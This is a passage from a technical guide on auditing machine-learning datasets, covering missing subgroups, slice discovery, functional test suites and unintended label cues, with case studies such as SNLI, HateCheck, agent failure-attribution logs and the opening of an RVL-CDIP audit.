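To measure the effect of a gap, the researchers trained a model to predict reoffending and tested it on 20 of the 100 Hispanic women in the data. With no Hispanic women in the training data, the model was right about fewer than half of these 20, although its overall accuracy was 76%. Adding up to 80 Hispanic women to the training data improved accuracy on the test group, with smaller gains after about 40, while overall accuracy stayed at 76%. The test group was so small that one person changes its accuracy by five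 points. A threshold of 30 to 40 examples is also specific to a table with four attributes, and photographs may need far more.

Checking many attributes at once can turn up too many gaps to fill. A set of 1,000 Airbnb listings with 13 attributes had several thousand maximal uncovered patterns, which are combinations of values that match fewer than 50 listings even though every more general combination matches at least 50. Only one of these patterns was a single value and fewer than 40 were pairs, so it makes sense to start with the most general gaps. An expert also has to cross out combinations that don't occur or don't matter, such as teenagers with graduate degrees.

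*Total Error Sheets for Datasets (TES-D)* (Fröhling, Sen and colleagues, 2023) offers a questionnaire about the target population, its subgroups, and whom or what the dataset's makers excluded, which can help with choosing the attributes. Some gaps are hard to express as attributes. *GH-ESD* (2025) points out that lists of attributes handle relations between objects badly. For instance, a dataset may have plenty of cows and fences but no cow behind a fence.

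### When the important attribute is not on the list

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a model that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.87, meaning a random X-ray with a collapsed lung had an 87% chance of scoring higher than a random one without. A radiologist reviewing its mistakes noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, a tube doctors insert to treat the condition.

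The classifier's AUC was 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without. About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, so the overall score mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already treated, and untreated patients are in much greater danger. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call such unrecognised subgroups hidden stratification. A list of diagnoses would not have revealed this subgroup, because a drain is a treatment.

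More detailed lists of subgroups help when an expert knows what to put on them. In another test, a radiologist had sorted 643 hip fractures by location and appearance. The model detected 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones. Reading a model's mistakes can uncover subgroups that nobody listed, but the reader has to notice the pattern, which is difficult if the subgroup is rare.

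### Letting a program group the errors

Slice discovery automates part of this search. A slice is a group of examples that share a characteristic, and the program looks for slices on which a model does badly. It needs a trained model and labelled examples that the model has not trained on. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, describe a well-known method with three steps:

1. A second network, trained on images with captions, converts each image into a list of numbers, so that similar images get similar numbers.
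2. A clustering program groups the images by these numbers, their labels and the model's predictions. A group therefore tends to contain similar images with the same kind of error.
3. The program describes each group with the phrase whose own numbers match it best.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 tasks in which they already knew of a weak slice, such as a subcategory that made up only 1–10% of its category. Domino found the slice in 36% of the tasks, compared with at most 23% for earlier methods. The researchers warn that such tools can give a false sense of security.

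The second network matters because a classifier's own internal features can hide the cause of its errors. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) explains that training encourages networks to ignore variation irrelevant to the label, which can include differences in how a machine took the image. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues clustered the classifier's own features, the clusters separated images with chest drains from those without them well. Only 17% of the images in the high-error cluster showed a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. But on X-rays of bones and joints, the same method failed to separate the subgroups they knew about.

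Slice discovery can find problems that grouping patients by recorded attributes misses. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on 22,281 chest X-rays with 20 recorded attributes, including age, sex and other illnesses. Slice discovery found groups on which the model's accuracy was below 60%, while most groups were at about 90%. None of the groups based on recorded attributes had accuracy that low.

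The most extreme case was a group of 738 skin images, 17 of them malignant, on which the model was only 5% accurate. But the clustering also used the model's predictions, so this group may be little more than a collection of false alarms. Low accuracy alone doesn't show that a group is a meaningful kind of example.

#### Whether people can interpret the groups

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people draw correct conclusions from such groups. Fifteen computer science students looked at groups of photographs and described the kinds of photograph they thought the model failed on, such as "broccoli on pizza". The researchers then found other photographs that fitted each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy was at least 20 points lower on those photographs than on photographs of the same object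 in general.

| What the students saw | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Groups from Domino | 73% |
| Groups from PlaneSpot, another slice discovery method | 49% |
| Random errors | 35% |

Only Domino was significantly better than random errors. Even when a description fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs in a group, it was correct 60% of the time, about the same as for the other groups. The programs tend to select errors, so a group may include several giraffes behind trees that the model missed but leave out the many that it found. The three students who saw each group all agreed on a description only a quarter of the time. An auditor should therefore test a description on new examples before paying for more data.

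Having a language model write the descriptions doesn't solve this. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) point out in *CB-SLICE* that a separate model has no access to how the classifier reached its decision, so its explanation may be wrong. Their method instead uses classifiers that first predict named concepts, such as "dark skin", and then calculate the label from them. It can trace an error to a particular concept, but someone or something has to supply the list of concepts, which may again be incomplete.

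Slice discovery also can't find a kind of example that the labelled data don't contain.

### Comparing the dataset with the place of use

Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, attribute most errors that models make with high confidence to a mismatch between the training data and the cases the models are used on, as in the camera-trap experiment. A new sample collected where a model is used can reveal such a mismatch.

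In the cow dataset above, 12% of the pictures were taken at night. Suppose 45% of the pictures from a farmer's cameras were taken at night. If the classifier recognises 96% of cows by day and 70% at night, it recognises about 93% of the cows in the dataset but only 84% of those on the farm. Comparing the shares of night pictures is an easy first step because it doesn't require any cow labels.

Random sampling is a poor way to find rare failures. Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, in *Beat the Machine*, consider a hate speech filter that misclassifies 5% of hateful pages and 5% of harmless ones. If one page in 1,000 is hateful, reviewers have to read about 20,000 pages to find a single hateful page that the filter missed. They will also find about 1,000 false alarms.

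#### Gaps between countries

Classifiers are often used in a different country from the one where their training data came from. Asudeh and colleagues mention a Nikon camera's blink warning that classified many East Asian people's open eyes as closed because the training data had too few East Asian faces.

*Position: Measure Dataset Diversity, Don't Just Claim It* (Zhao, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) describes a collection of English-language tweets that its makers presented as diverse. The tweets came from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Ireland, but not from other English-speaking countries such as Botswana and Singapore. The makers said that the number of local crowd workers had limited them. To counter the American and European bias of earlier collections, the makers of another dataset employed photographers in 63 countries.

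The number of images from each country is only a rough guide to what a dataset lacks. For SA-1B, a collection of 11 million images, a program inferred each image's country from its caption, and such a program can confuse the country of Georgia with the American state. National totals also hide differences within a country, such as those between cities and villages. These counts don't measure how well a model works in each place, either; that requires labelled test examples from there.

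The definition of a category can change between countries too. In *SEAHateCheck*, Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues (2026) built hate speech tests for Southeast Asia and asked local experts which groups to protect. The list included age groups for Thailand and Vietnam, but not for Indonesia or the Philippines. An abusive remark about old people could therefore count as hate speech in the tests for Thailand but not in those for Indonesia.

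#### Claims of diversity

Zhao and colleagues reviewed 135 image and text datasets whose makers presented them as more diverse or less biased. Only 52.9% of the datasets came with an explanation of why the task needed diverse data. For 48.5%, the makers evaluated the dataset by how well a model performed with it, which is weak evidence of diversity because a model can also score well by relying on unintended cues. For 13 of the 21 datasets collected directly from the real world, the makers left out information about where and when the data was collected, or who collected it.

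Dataset makers can use the same word to mean different things. The makers of two of the datasets claimed to include diverse weather, but one dataset distinguished nine types and the other only three. Some makers also argued that a large dataset is automatically diverse, which Zhao and colleagues dispute. A claim of diversity is more useful if it lists the attributes, their values and the number of examples for each.

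### Paying people to find confident errors

People can look for failures that are too rare to appear in a random sample. Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* defines unknown unknowns as examples on which a model is confident but wrong. Selecting the examples with the lowest model confidence doesn't find these, because the model's confidence on them is high.

Attenberg and colleagues paid crowd workers to find web pages that a classifier would get wrong. The workers could see the classifier's answer immediately, and other people checked the pages they submitted. The payment rose with the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer, up to 50 cents. In an early version, workers mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged as hateful, because those were easier to find. The researchers then created a separate task for finding hateful pages that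 the classifier had missed.

The hate speech classifier misclassified 27% of the pages that workers submitted, compared with 9% of a random sample spread evenly over its confidence scores. For a classifier of adult content, the rates were 25% and 16%. About a quarter of the errors that workers found were severe, meaning that the classifier labeled an offensive page harmless with complete confidence.

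These percentages can't be used as error rates, because the workers were looking for failures. They also found only the failures they thought to look for, and a group that shares the builder's background may overlook the same things the builder missed. *Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification* describes a later public challenge that rewarded participants for finding misclassified photographs in the Open Images collection. The organisers argued that test sets contain too few difficult and ambiguous pictures.

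### Testing one ability at a time

A functional test suite divides a task into specific abilities and tests each with its own examples. Someone has to name the abilities and write the examples, but the suite works on any model that returns an answer, including commercial ones whose training data are secret. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built one for English hate speech, *HateCheck*. They reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate, which gave them 59 candidate abilities. They kept 29 and wrote 3,728 short test cases.

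The table shows the percentage of correct answers on four of the tests for two research models based on BERT and two commercial ones.

| Test | Correct label | First BERT model | Second BERT model | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open hatred of a group | Hateful | 88.6 | 90.7 | 98.6 | 7.9 |
| Negated hate, such as "No [group] deserves to die" | Not hateful | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
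| Condemning a hateful statement while quoting it | Not hateful | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| Neutral mention of a group | Not hateful | 20.6 | 58.7 | 84.1 | 100.0 |

Perspective flagged nearly all the openly hateful sentences, but also nearly all the sentences that rejected hatred. This suggests that it relied on particular words, and that its training data had too few harmless sentences containing them. SiftNinja did well on the harmless sentences only because it rarely flagged anything. Testing a classifier on only hateful or only harmless sentences can therefore be misleading.

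Newer models made some of the same mistakes. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports that Llama-3 got 94% of the harmless quotations wrong, Flan-T5 85% and Mistral 77%. The best models of late 2026 are much stronger than these, but builders can run the same tests on them.

HateCheck leaves out humour, because the experts disagreed about when a joke is hateful, and anything that depends on the surrounding conversation. Even a perfect score wouldn't show how a model handles those cases. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023), in *Functionality learning through specification instructions*, note that every suite leaves some important behaviour untested. For example, one suite checks that the names of people and places don't affect whether a sentence counts as positive, but doesn't check the names of organisations.

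### Examples that almost belong

A dataset may lack near misses, which are examples that resemble members of a category but don't belong to it, as well as actual members. Builders usually think first about the missing members. The idea that near misses are especially useful for teaching a machine goes back to work by Winston in 1970, according to Attenberg and colleagues.

Suppose a dataset for recognizing cows has 1,000 varied cow pictures and 1,000 random pictures without cows, five of which show horses or bison. The rule "large four-legged animal" is right on 1,995 of the 2,000 pictures, or 99.75%. More cow pictures would only raise that figure. Adding 200 pictures of horses and bison lowers the rule's accuracy to 1,995 out of 2,200, or 91%, so training pushes the model much more strongly toward a better rule.

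Random negatives rarely include enough near misses, so dataset builders have to search for them, for instance with the names of similar categories. The boundary cases in the annotation guidelines are another good source. Röttger and colleagues wrote each harmless test case by slightly altering a hateful one, turning "I hate immigrants" into "I love immigrants". The audit of RVL-CDIP, discussed later, shows a related problem in a collection whose documents come from a narrow range of sources.

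### Filling the gaps

New examples collected where the model will be used are the safest addition, because they include variation that nobody thought to list. Copying cases from a test suite into the training data works less well. Luz de Araujo and Roth report that this improves the tested abilities, but the improvement often doesn't carry over to others, and the model can get worse in general. The builder also needs new test cases to measure any improvement, because the model has already trained on the old ones.

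With a language model, the builder can instead state the missing rule in the prompt. Luz de Araujo and Roth wrote one instruction for each ability, such as "typos in the question are irrelevant to the answer". These instructions lowered average performance for models with fewer than a billion parameters but raised it for models with three billion or more. The larger models sometimes improved even on abilities whose instruction the researchers had left out.

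Dataset builders can also generate the missing examples. Ng and colleagues began with translated sentence templates, and native speakers approved 13,579 of the resulting test cases. The templates missed much of the local slang, so they had a language model write another 19,802 cases in a more colloquial style. Slang was the hardest part of the tests.

Generating the cases saved a lot of work, partly because native speakers checked only 400 of them. The generated sentences were about 50% longer than the translated ones. If a builder added such sentences to only one category of a training set, length would become an unintended cue for that category.

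A builder can also generate images of exactly the combinations that a coverage table lacks, such as partly hidden cows on sand at night. But Zhao and colleagues caution that synthetic data may differ from real data in ways that affect a model, and an image generator may have been trained on few examples of an unusual combination. The builder therefore still needs some real photographs of cows on sand at night, kept out of training, to test whether the generated images helped.

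## Finding unintended cues that predict the label

A dataset can contain features that predict the label without being part of the concept, even when every label is correct and no kind of example is missing. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes correlations that already exist in the world, such as cows on grass or waterbirds in front of water, from those that come from how people gathered the data. For example, if one photographer supplied most of the waterbird pictures and signed them, the signature predicts "waterbird". Whether a feature is unintended depends on the task, so water would be the right cue if the task were to sort pictures by habitat.

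Instructions to annotators can create cues too. For SNLI, a large dataset for natural language inference, crowd workers read a photo caption (the premise) and wrote three new sentences (hypotheses): one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the guidelines gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example of a true hypothesis. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) reports that "animal" and "outdoors" were two of the words that most strongly predicted a true hypothesis. To write false hypotheses, workers often used words like "nobody" or said that someone was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. The word "cat" also predicted a false hypothesis, probably because many of the photos showed dogs.

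All of these sentences are labeled correctly, and the pattern appears only when someone counts words across thousands of examples. Four kinds of test can find such cues, and the table lists them roughly in order of increasing effort. A positive result is one that suggests a cue.

| Test | Cow example | What a positive result shows | What a negative result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on part of the input | Cover the animal and train on the rest | Something in that part predicts the label | Cues in other parts, or in combinations of parts |
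| Erase or move the suspected cue | Replace the grass with sand | The trained model depends on the cue, if a similar harmless edit costs less | Other cues, and traces that the edit left behind |
| Compare pairs that differ in what should matter | The same meadow with and without a cow | The model misses the deciding feature, or can't handle the edited input | Differences that no pair covers |
| Inspect the trained model | Find the image areas that raise the "cow" score | A suspect, which an edit must confirm | Almost everything, because the method may miss what the model uses |

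### Training on part of the input

A hypothesis alone should not reveal whether it follows from a premise. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on SNLI's hypotheses without the premises, and it was right 67.0% of the time, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied texts, the classifier scored about 53%, compared with 35% for the same baseline.

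They then divided the test examples into easy ones, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three models that saw both sentences scored 86.5% overall, 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. The overall score therefore overstated the model's ability to compare sentences. But the model can't have relied only on the classifier's cues, or it would have failed on the hard examples.

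*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found similar cues when language models wrote the hypotheses instead of crowd workers. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses did much better on other models' hypotheses than on SNLI, which suggests that language models produce similar writing patterns.

*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, October 2026) reports a more extreme case, in tests where an AI judge reads the log of another AI agent's work and must find the step that caused a failure. This should require comparing steps, since an agent may, for example, declare a book ready to be placed when an earlier step shows that the book isn't there. Yet a classifier that counted words in one step at a time found the faulty step in all 311 logs of an agent called ALFAgent, while GPT-4.1, which read the whole log, found it in 58.8%. The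 classifier also found the faulty step in 95.2% of 3,276 logs of another agent.

The cue came from how the benchmark's makers produced the failures. They added an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step and then let the agent continue, so the faulty step was worded differently from the rest. In ALFAgent's logs, the agent's written reasoning also stopped right after the faulty step in 310 of the 311 cases. Picking the last step with any reasoning would therefore find the error in those 310 cases, regardless of what the reasoning said.

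A cue can also show that the category itself is unclear. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that only 11.1% of the failures in the benchmark τ-bench have a decisive step that replaying the log can verify. For the others, the labelled step is set by convention, usually as the point where the agent gives up, so always choosing the last step is almost always right. Among the failures with a verified step, position predicts the label barely better than chance.

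#### When the partial input is not enough

A low score on part of the input doesn't clear a dataset. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, demonstrated this by adding one code word to each premise and one to each hypothesis in SNLI. The label depended on the combination:

| | Hypothesis code B | Hypothesis code D | Hypothesis code F |
|---|---|---|---|
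| Premise code A | True | Possible | False |
| Premise code C | False | True | Possible |
| Premise code E | Possible | False | True |

Each code word appears equally often with all three labels, so neither sentence's code predicts the label by itself. But a model given both sentences can get a perfect score using only the two codes.

SNLI itself contains weaker cues of this sort. A model that saw only the hypothesis scored 70.1%, and adding just the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%. In one newly solved example, the premise described a boy smiling at a camera and the hypothesis said the boy was crying. The model correctly predicted a contradiction from "camera" and "crying", although a person who saw only those words would not find them contradictory.

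In images, covering the object can introduce a new cue. If only the cow pictures have a grey patch, or the patch is shaped like a cow, a classifier can predict the label from the patch. The builder should cover rectangles of similar size and position in the pictures with and without cows.

### Erasing or moving the cue

Training a model on only part of the input can show that a cue predicts the label, but not whether a model trained on the full input uses that cue. An auditor can test this by changing the cue without changing the correct label, then checking whether the model's prediction changes. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) calls this an invariance test.

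Xu and Gao filled the empty steps after ALFAgent's error with plausible reasoning, so that the reasoning continued to the end of the log. They compared general-purpose judges with judges fine-tuned on the benchmark's labels.

| Judge | Accuracy on the original logs | Points lost when the reasoning continued |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8% | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.2% | 9.0 |
| Fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters (two runs) | 99.7–100% | 31 and 36 |
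| Fine-tuned model with 1.5 billion parameters (two runs) | 99.7–100% | 98 and 99 |

The fine-tuned judges had learned to depend on where the reasoning stopped. The added text may also have made the task harder, so the researchers measured that effect separately. Without fine-tuning, the 8-billion-parameter model lost only 4.5 points, and the one-step classifier, which has no access to where the reasoning stops, lost 9.0. The added text therefore explains only a small part of the fine-tuned judges' large losses.

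The fine-tuned judges switched to the new last step in at most 8.4% of their answers, and most of their wrong answers were other steps after the error. Counting only the answers that followed the cue would have badly underestimated the judges' dependence on it, so an auditor should also measure the loss of accuracy.

Deleting a feature is riskier than moving it. Moving the point where the reasoning stopped hardly affected the general-purpose judges, but they lost 42 to 46 points when Xu and Gao deleted all the reasoning, because they had relied on it as evidence. A useful control is an edit of the same size to something that shouldn't affect the label.

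An edit can also leave most of the cue in place. Rewording the faulty step changed GPT-4.1's accuracy by only 1.4 points, within the margin of error. But the one-step classifier still found the error in 273 of 285 reworded logs, so this result is weak evidence of how GPT-4.1 would perform if the wording cue were gone.

### Comparing pairs that differ in what matters

A sensitivity test makes the smallest change to an example that should change its label. In language inference, a tester could keep the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" and edit the premise so that the dogs are in a kitchen instead of a field. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) discusses such edits as a way to check whether a model ignores the premise. A contrast set is a collection of examples with small, expert-made changes like these.

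Pairs of examples that share a cue but have different labels make it easy to detect a rule that relies only on that cue. Suppose a dataset builder has 100 photographs of cows in meadows and removes the cow from a copy of each. The rule "grass means cow" is right on half of the 200 pictures, but never on both pictures in a pair. Counting the pairs with both pictures classified correctly therefore separates this rule from a moderately good cow detector much more clearly than accuracy on individual pictures does.

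A model can also fail because the edit introduces something unfamiliar. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, tested whether models assume that a hypothesis follows from a premise whenever it reuses the premise's words. The language model RoBERTa was right on 56.2% of one set of counterexamples and 93.6% of another. The first set included passive sentences and other constructions that were rare in the training data, so the low score partly reflected the model's weak grasp of grammar.

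#### Training on the edited examples

Builders can add such edits to the training data, but the edits can create new cues. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) analyses when edits stop single words from predicting the label. To do this, under strong simplifying assumptions, the edits should flip the label about half the time for every word.

In a dataset of yes-or-no questions, edits flipped the answer 43% of the time for the median word, and almost no word in the edited questions detectably predicted the answer. In a set of film reviews, every edit flipped the label. The edited reviews contained about as many predictive words as the originals, because a word that had predicted a positive label and survived the editing now predicted a negative one. This analysis covers only the edited reviews. In a dataset that combines both versions, a word that an edit leaves in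 place appears once with each label.

### Inspecting what the model relies on

Inspection is most useful when nobody yet suspects a particular cue. An auditor can look at the weights of a simple classifier, highlight the parts of an input that affect the score, or retrieve the training examples that a network represents as most similar to a given input.

A cue that seems obvious may not explain a classifier's accuracy. On ALFAgent's logs, the one-step classifier was still 98.4% accurate after the deletion of phrases such as "repetitive loop", which recurred in the faulty steps and seemed to give away the label. Its largest weights were on common words such as "already", "so" and "now", which few people would have suspected.

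Another approach is to give a model only the suspected cue. Gardner and colleagues took a model trained on SNLI and gave it single words as input. The words most strongly associated with a label in the data raised the model's probability for that label by 8 to 15 percentage points, compared with the least associated words. One-word inputs are unnatural, so the effect in real sentences may differ.

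Researchers also look for concepts inside a network. They record its internal activity on examples with and without a concept, then train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two apart. The probe's coefficients define a direction in the network's activity that is meant to represent the concept. But *Probing the Probes* (2025) found that probes often achieve high accuracy while relying heavily on unintended cues that merely accompany the concept. For example, an accurate "cow" probe may be detecting pasture, so an auditor still has to test it on cows in other settings.

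### Guessing which dataset a picture came from

The same tests can reveal differences between whole datasets. *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (Torralba and Efros, 2011) introduced a game called "Name That Dataset", in which a program predicts which of 12 image collections a picture came from. The program did clearly better than chance, which it could not have done if all the collections were fair samples of the visual world. Many dataset builders responded by making their collections larger and more varied.

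Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the game of guessing which dataset a picture came from, using three huge collections that people had considered diverse: YFCC (photos from Flickr), and CC and DataComp (both gathered from the wider web). A neural network trained on a million pictures from each identified the source of new pictures 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. Twenty machine learning researchers, who could browse the training pictures as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%. As a control, Liu and He randomly divided YFCC pictures into three artificial datasets. A network trained on these did no better than chance on new pictures, so the earlier success depended on real differences between the collections.

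#### What gives the dataset away

Liu and He blurred the pictures, changed their colours and added noise. Accuracy mostly stayed above 75%, which they took as evidence that the network used more than technical traces such as image compression. In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) then removed different kinds of information from all the pictures and retrained the network each time.

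| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The original picture | 82.0% |
| A version rebuilt from a compressed code | 77.4% |
| The outlines of the objects | 73.2% |
| A one-sentence description written by another model | 63.8% |
| The picture's average colour | 48.5% |
| Nothing (random guessing) | 33.3% |

The score for descriptions is the best evidence that the collections differ in content, because a description of an image contains little information about its file format. YFCC has more outdoor scenes, while DataComp has many digital graphics.

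In *What Are We Really Measuring?*, Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) argue that most of the network's success comes from image resolution. The collections contain pictures of different sizes, and resizing them to a single size leaves traces. When given 1,000 meaningless textures at 100 by 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp, trained networks assigned 75–83% of them to DataComp. Resizing all the pictures in two steps, which weakens the traces, lowered accuracy from about 85% to 70%.

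They also grouped the pictures by content without telling the program which collection each came from. The three groups matched the three collections only 47% of the time, and the researchers conclude that the collections differ little in content.

The texture experiment is convincing evidence that networks use resolution, but the grouping experiment is weaker evidence that content hardly matters. If one collection were 60% landscapes and 40% products, and another were the reverse, a program that grouped the pictures perfectly by content would match the collections only 60% of the time, even though the difference is large enough to affect training. The collections probably differ in both content and resolution.

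These experiments show that size and variety don't make a collection a fair sample of the world, though they don't show that any of the collections is useless. They also show why it is risky to take different categories from different sources. If all the cows come from one collection and all the other pictures from another, a classifier can score well by recognising the collection.

Builders can run the same test on their own data by training a model to distinguish the dataset's pictures from pictures taken where the classifier will be used, or one supplier's cow pictures from another's. If the model succeeds, the transformations in the table can help show why. If it fails, the two sets may still differ, because the model may have been too weak or trained on too few pictures.

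### Whether every simple predictor is spurious

The tests find features that predict the label, but someone still has to decide which are unintended. For tasks meant to test language understanding, Gardner and colleagues propose treating any single word that predicts the label as an unintended cue. "Amazing" usually appears in positive film reviews, but it can also appear in a negative one, as in "an amazing waste of time". A competent reader works out the meaning from the whole sentence, so a model that relies on the word has learned how reviewers tend to write rather than how to understand them.

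They also show how easily such correlations arise. Suppose that reviews containing "amazing" would be positive half the time in an ideal dataset, but the collector rejects a share r of the negative ones. The share that is positive becomes

1 / (1 + (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r).

With r = 0.2, this is 55.6%. To check whether such a share differs from one half by more than chance, they calculate

z = (p − 0.5) / √(0.25 / n),

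where p is the observed share and n is the number of times the word appears. With 100 appearances, z is about 1.1, which could easily be chance. With 2,000 appearances, z is about 5, enough to stand out even in a test of 28,000 words at once. Collecting more data in the same way therefore makes the bias easier for a model to detect and use. SNLI contained many more predictive words than earlier studies had noticed.

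#### Features that belong to the concept

The main objection is that some simple features ought to predict the label. Joshi and colleagues separate two questions about a feature:

- **Necessity:** if an example has the feature and the label, how likely is the label to change when something else replaces the feature?
- **Sufficiency:** if an example has neither, how likely is adding the feature to produce the label?

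A director's name in a film review is neither necessary nor sufficient for a positive label, so a model should ignore it. The word "not" is often necessary for a contradiction, since removing it changes the meaning, but it isn't sufficient, so a model has to use it together with the rest of the sentence. When researchers removed information about negation from a model's internal representation, the model's performance fell significantly.

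Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, makes a similar distinction with the sentence "the pizza was amazing". If reviewers like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" predict a positive label. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" doesn't change the sentiment, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. Gardner and colleagues' rule that no single word should predict the label treats the two words alike. Eisenstein also shows that even in a tiny artificial language, words satisfy this rule only if several frequencies balance exactly. Almost every real dataset will break it, so people need knowledge of the task to identify which correlations are harmful.

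Balancing the data until no correlation remains does not solve the problem. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, give a small training set in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, but a model can still memorise the four pairs and then misclassify "not very good". Balancing pairs of words as well would leave the model nothing to learn from these examples. They add that some correlations are useful defaults, such as the assumption that people are happy to receive a gift.

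Gardner and colleagues partly accept this point, since they call "amazing" a useful feature for anyone who just wants to classify reviews. Their rule is reasonable for a test of language understanding but too strict for most training datasets. A dataset builder can use their statistic to list suspect features, then ask for each whether changing only that feature would ever change the correct label. Changing the grass would not, but changing the horns or hooves might, depending on how much else of the animal is visible.

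Deleting all the examples that contain a suspected cue can backfire. Gururangan and colleagues point out that removing every contradiction with the word "no" would make the word predict the other two labels. A gentler method gives less weight in training to examples that are easy for a model that sees only the hypothesis. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), leaving out this step lowered accuracy on the ordinary SNLI test by 0.20 percentage points, so the step did not reduce accuracy there. But that test contains the same cues as the training data, so it can't measure how much less the model relies on them.

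### Learning several rules and asking a person

Sometimes two features predict the label perfectly, as shape and position did for the stars and moons. The company Aligned AI designed its HappyFaces benchmark to create this situation. Each picture shows a face with a word written across it. In the labelled pictures, every smiling face has the word "HAPPY" and every other face has "SAD", so the category could be the expression or the word.

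The benchmark also provides unlabelled pictures, some of which combine a smile with "SAD" or an unsmiling face with "HAPPY". A program must use them to produce two classifiers, one for each feature. A person can then label a single conflicting picture. If they label a smiling face marked "SAD" as happy, the intended concept is the expression. That label determines how to classify all the conflicting pictures, so it is much more useful than another ordinary label.

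One method, DivDis, trains several classifiers that all fit the labelled pictures but whose answers on the unlabelled ones are as statistically independent as possible. It works best when the word and the expression disagree in about half of the unlabelled pictures, because the two are then unrelated. Real collections may contain far fewer such pictures, so the benchmark rewards methods that need only a few. A score has to be well above 75% to show that the classifiers have learned different features. If the word and the expression disagree in half the test pictures and both classifiers have learned to read the word, the one scored on the word is always right and the one scored on the expression is right half the time, which averages 75%.

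The benchmark is easier than real work in one respect, because its makers knew there were exactly two features. Someone who knows this could crop the pictures to separate the face from the word. In an unfamiliar dataset, all the classifiers might share a third cue, and the person would be choosing between two wrong rules. The method also needs unlabelled pictures in which the features conflict. If a farmer's cameras never show a cow off the grass, the method can't separate "cow" from "cow on grass".

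For text, a language model can write the missing examples. Khani and Ribeiro (2023), in *Collaborative Alignment of NLP models*, consider a user who wants to teach a sentiment classifier that mentioning a religion is neutral. Adding neutral sentences such as "I'm Muslim" could teach the classifier that every sentence about religion is neutral, including "I love Islam". Their system, CoAlign, trains a small model on the user's examples alone and a general model on all the data. GPT-3 then generates sentences on which the two models are likely to disagree, and the user labels them. Each label corrects at least one of the models, and the process repeats until the models agree.

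Two models can agree and both be wrong, so CoAlign sometimes also asks about sentences on which they agree. Examples from other users also help reveal such mistakes. If one user has taught a classifier to recognise bananas by their yellow colour, the mistake becomes visible when another user adds examples of corn.

A dataset builder who already knows which rule is right can sometimes state it without waiting to be asked. Gao and colleagues did this when they trained a model with correct and misleading descriptions. But builders have to notice the unintended rule before they can describe it as misleading, and the earlier tests can help them find it.

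## One audit from start to finish: 400,000 scanned documents

RVL-CDIP is the standard dataset for testing programs that recognise types of document. It has 400,000 scanned pages in 16 categories, such as letters, invoices and resumes, with 320,000 pages for training and 40,000 each for validation and testing. In October 2026, Stefan Larson and Kevin Leach published *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, an unusually complete audit of the dataset. They reviewed every label, searched for duplicates and unintended cues, tested models on newer documents, then repaired the faults and measured again.

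The pages come from about seven million documents that lawsuits forced American tobacco companies to release. Library staff probably assigned the document types afterwards. RVL-CDIP uses its 16 categories partly because each had at least 25,000 examples in this archive. The best published accuracy is 98.8%, which makes the task look almost solved.

The auditors dealt with privacy first. They found sensitive personal data on 15,956 pages, including 2,342 US Social Security numbers. Automatic detectors could not replace human readers, since the worst of the four they tried missed 30% of the documents with a Social Security number. A program then replaced the marked details with realistic invented ones. The replacements didn't change any of an image classifier's predictions on 445 resumes, so the auditors used the cleaned pages for the rest of the audit.

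### Writing definitions for an existing dataset

Nobody had published definitions of the 16 categories, so the auditors read 1,000 training pages from each to write their own. Most categories were mixtures. "Resume", for example, includes ordinary CVs, biographical sketches from grant applications, executives' biographies written in the third person, and business cards.

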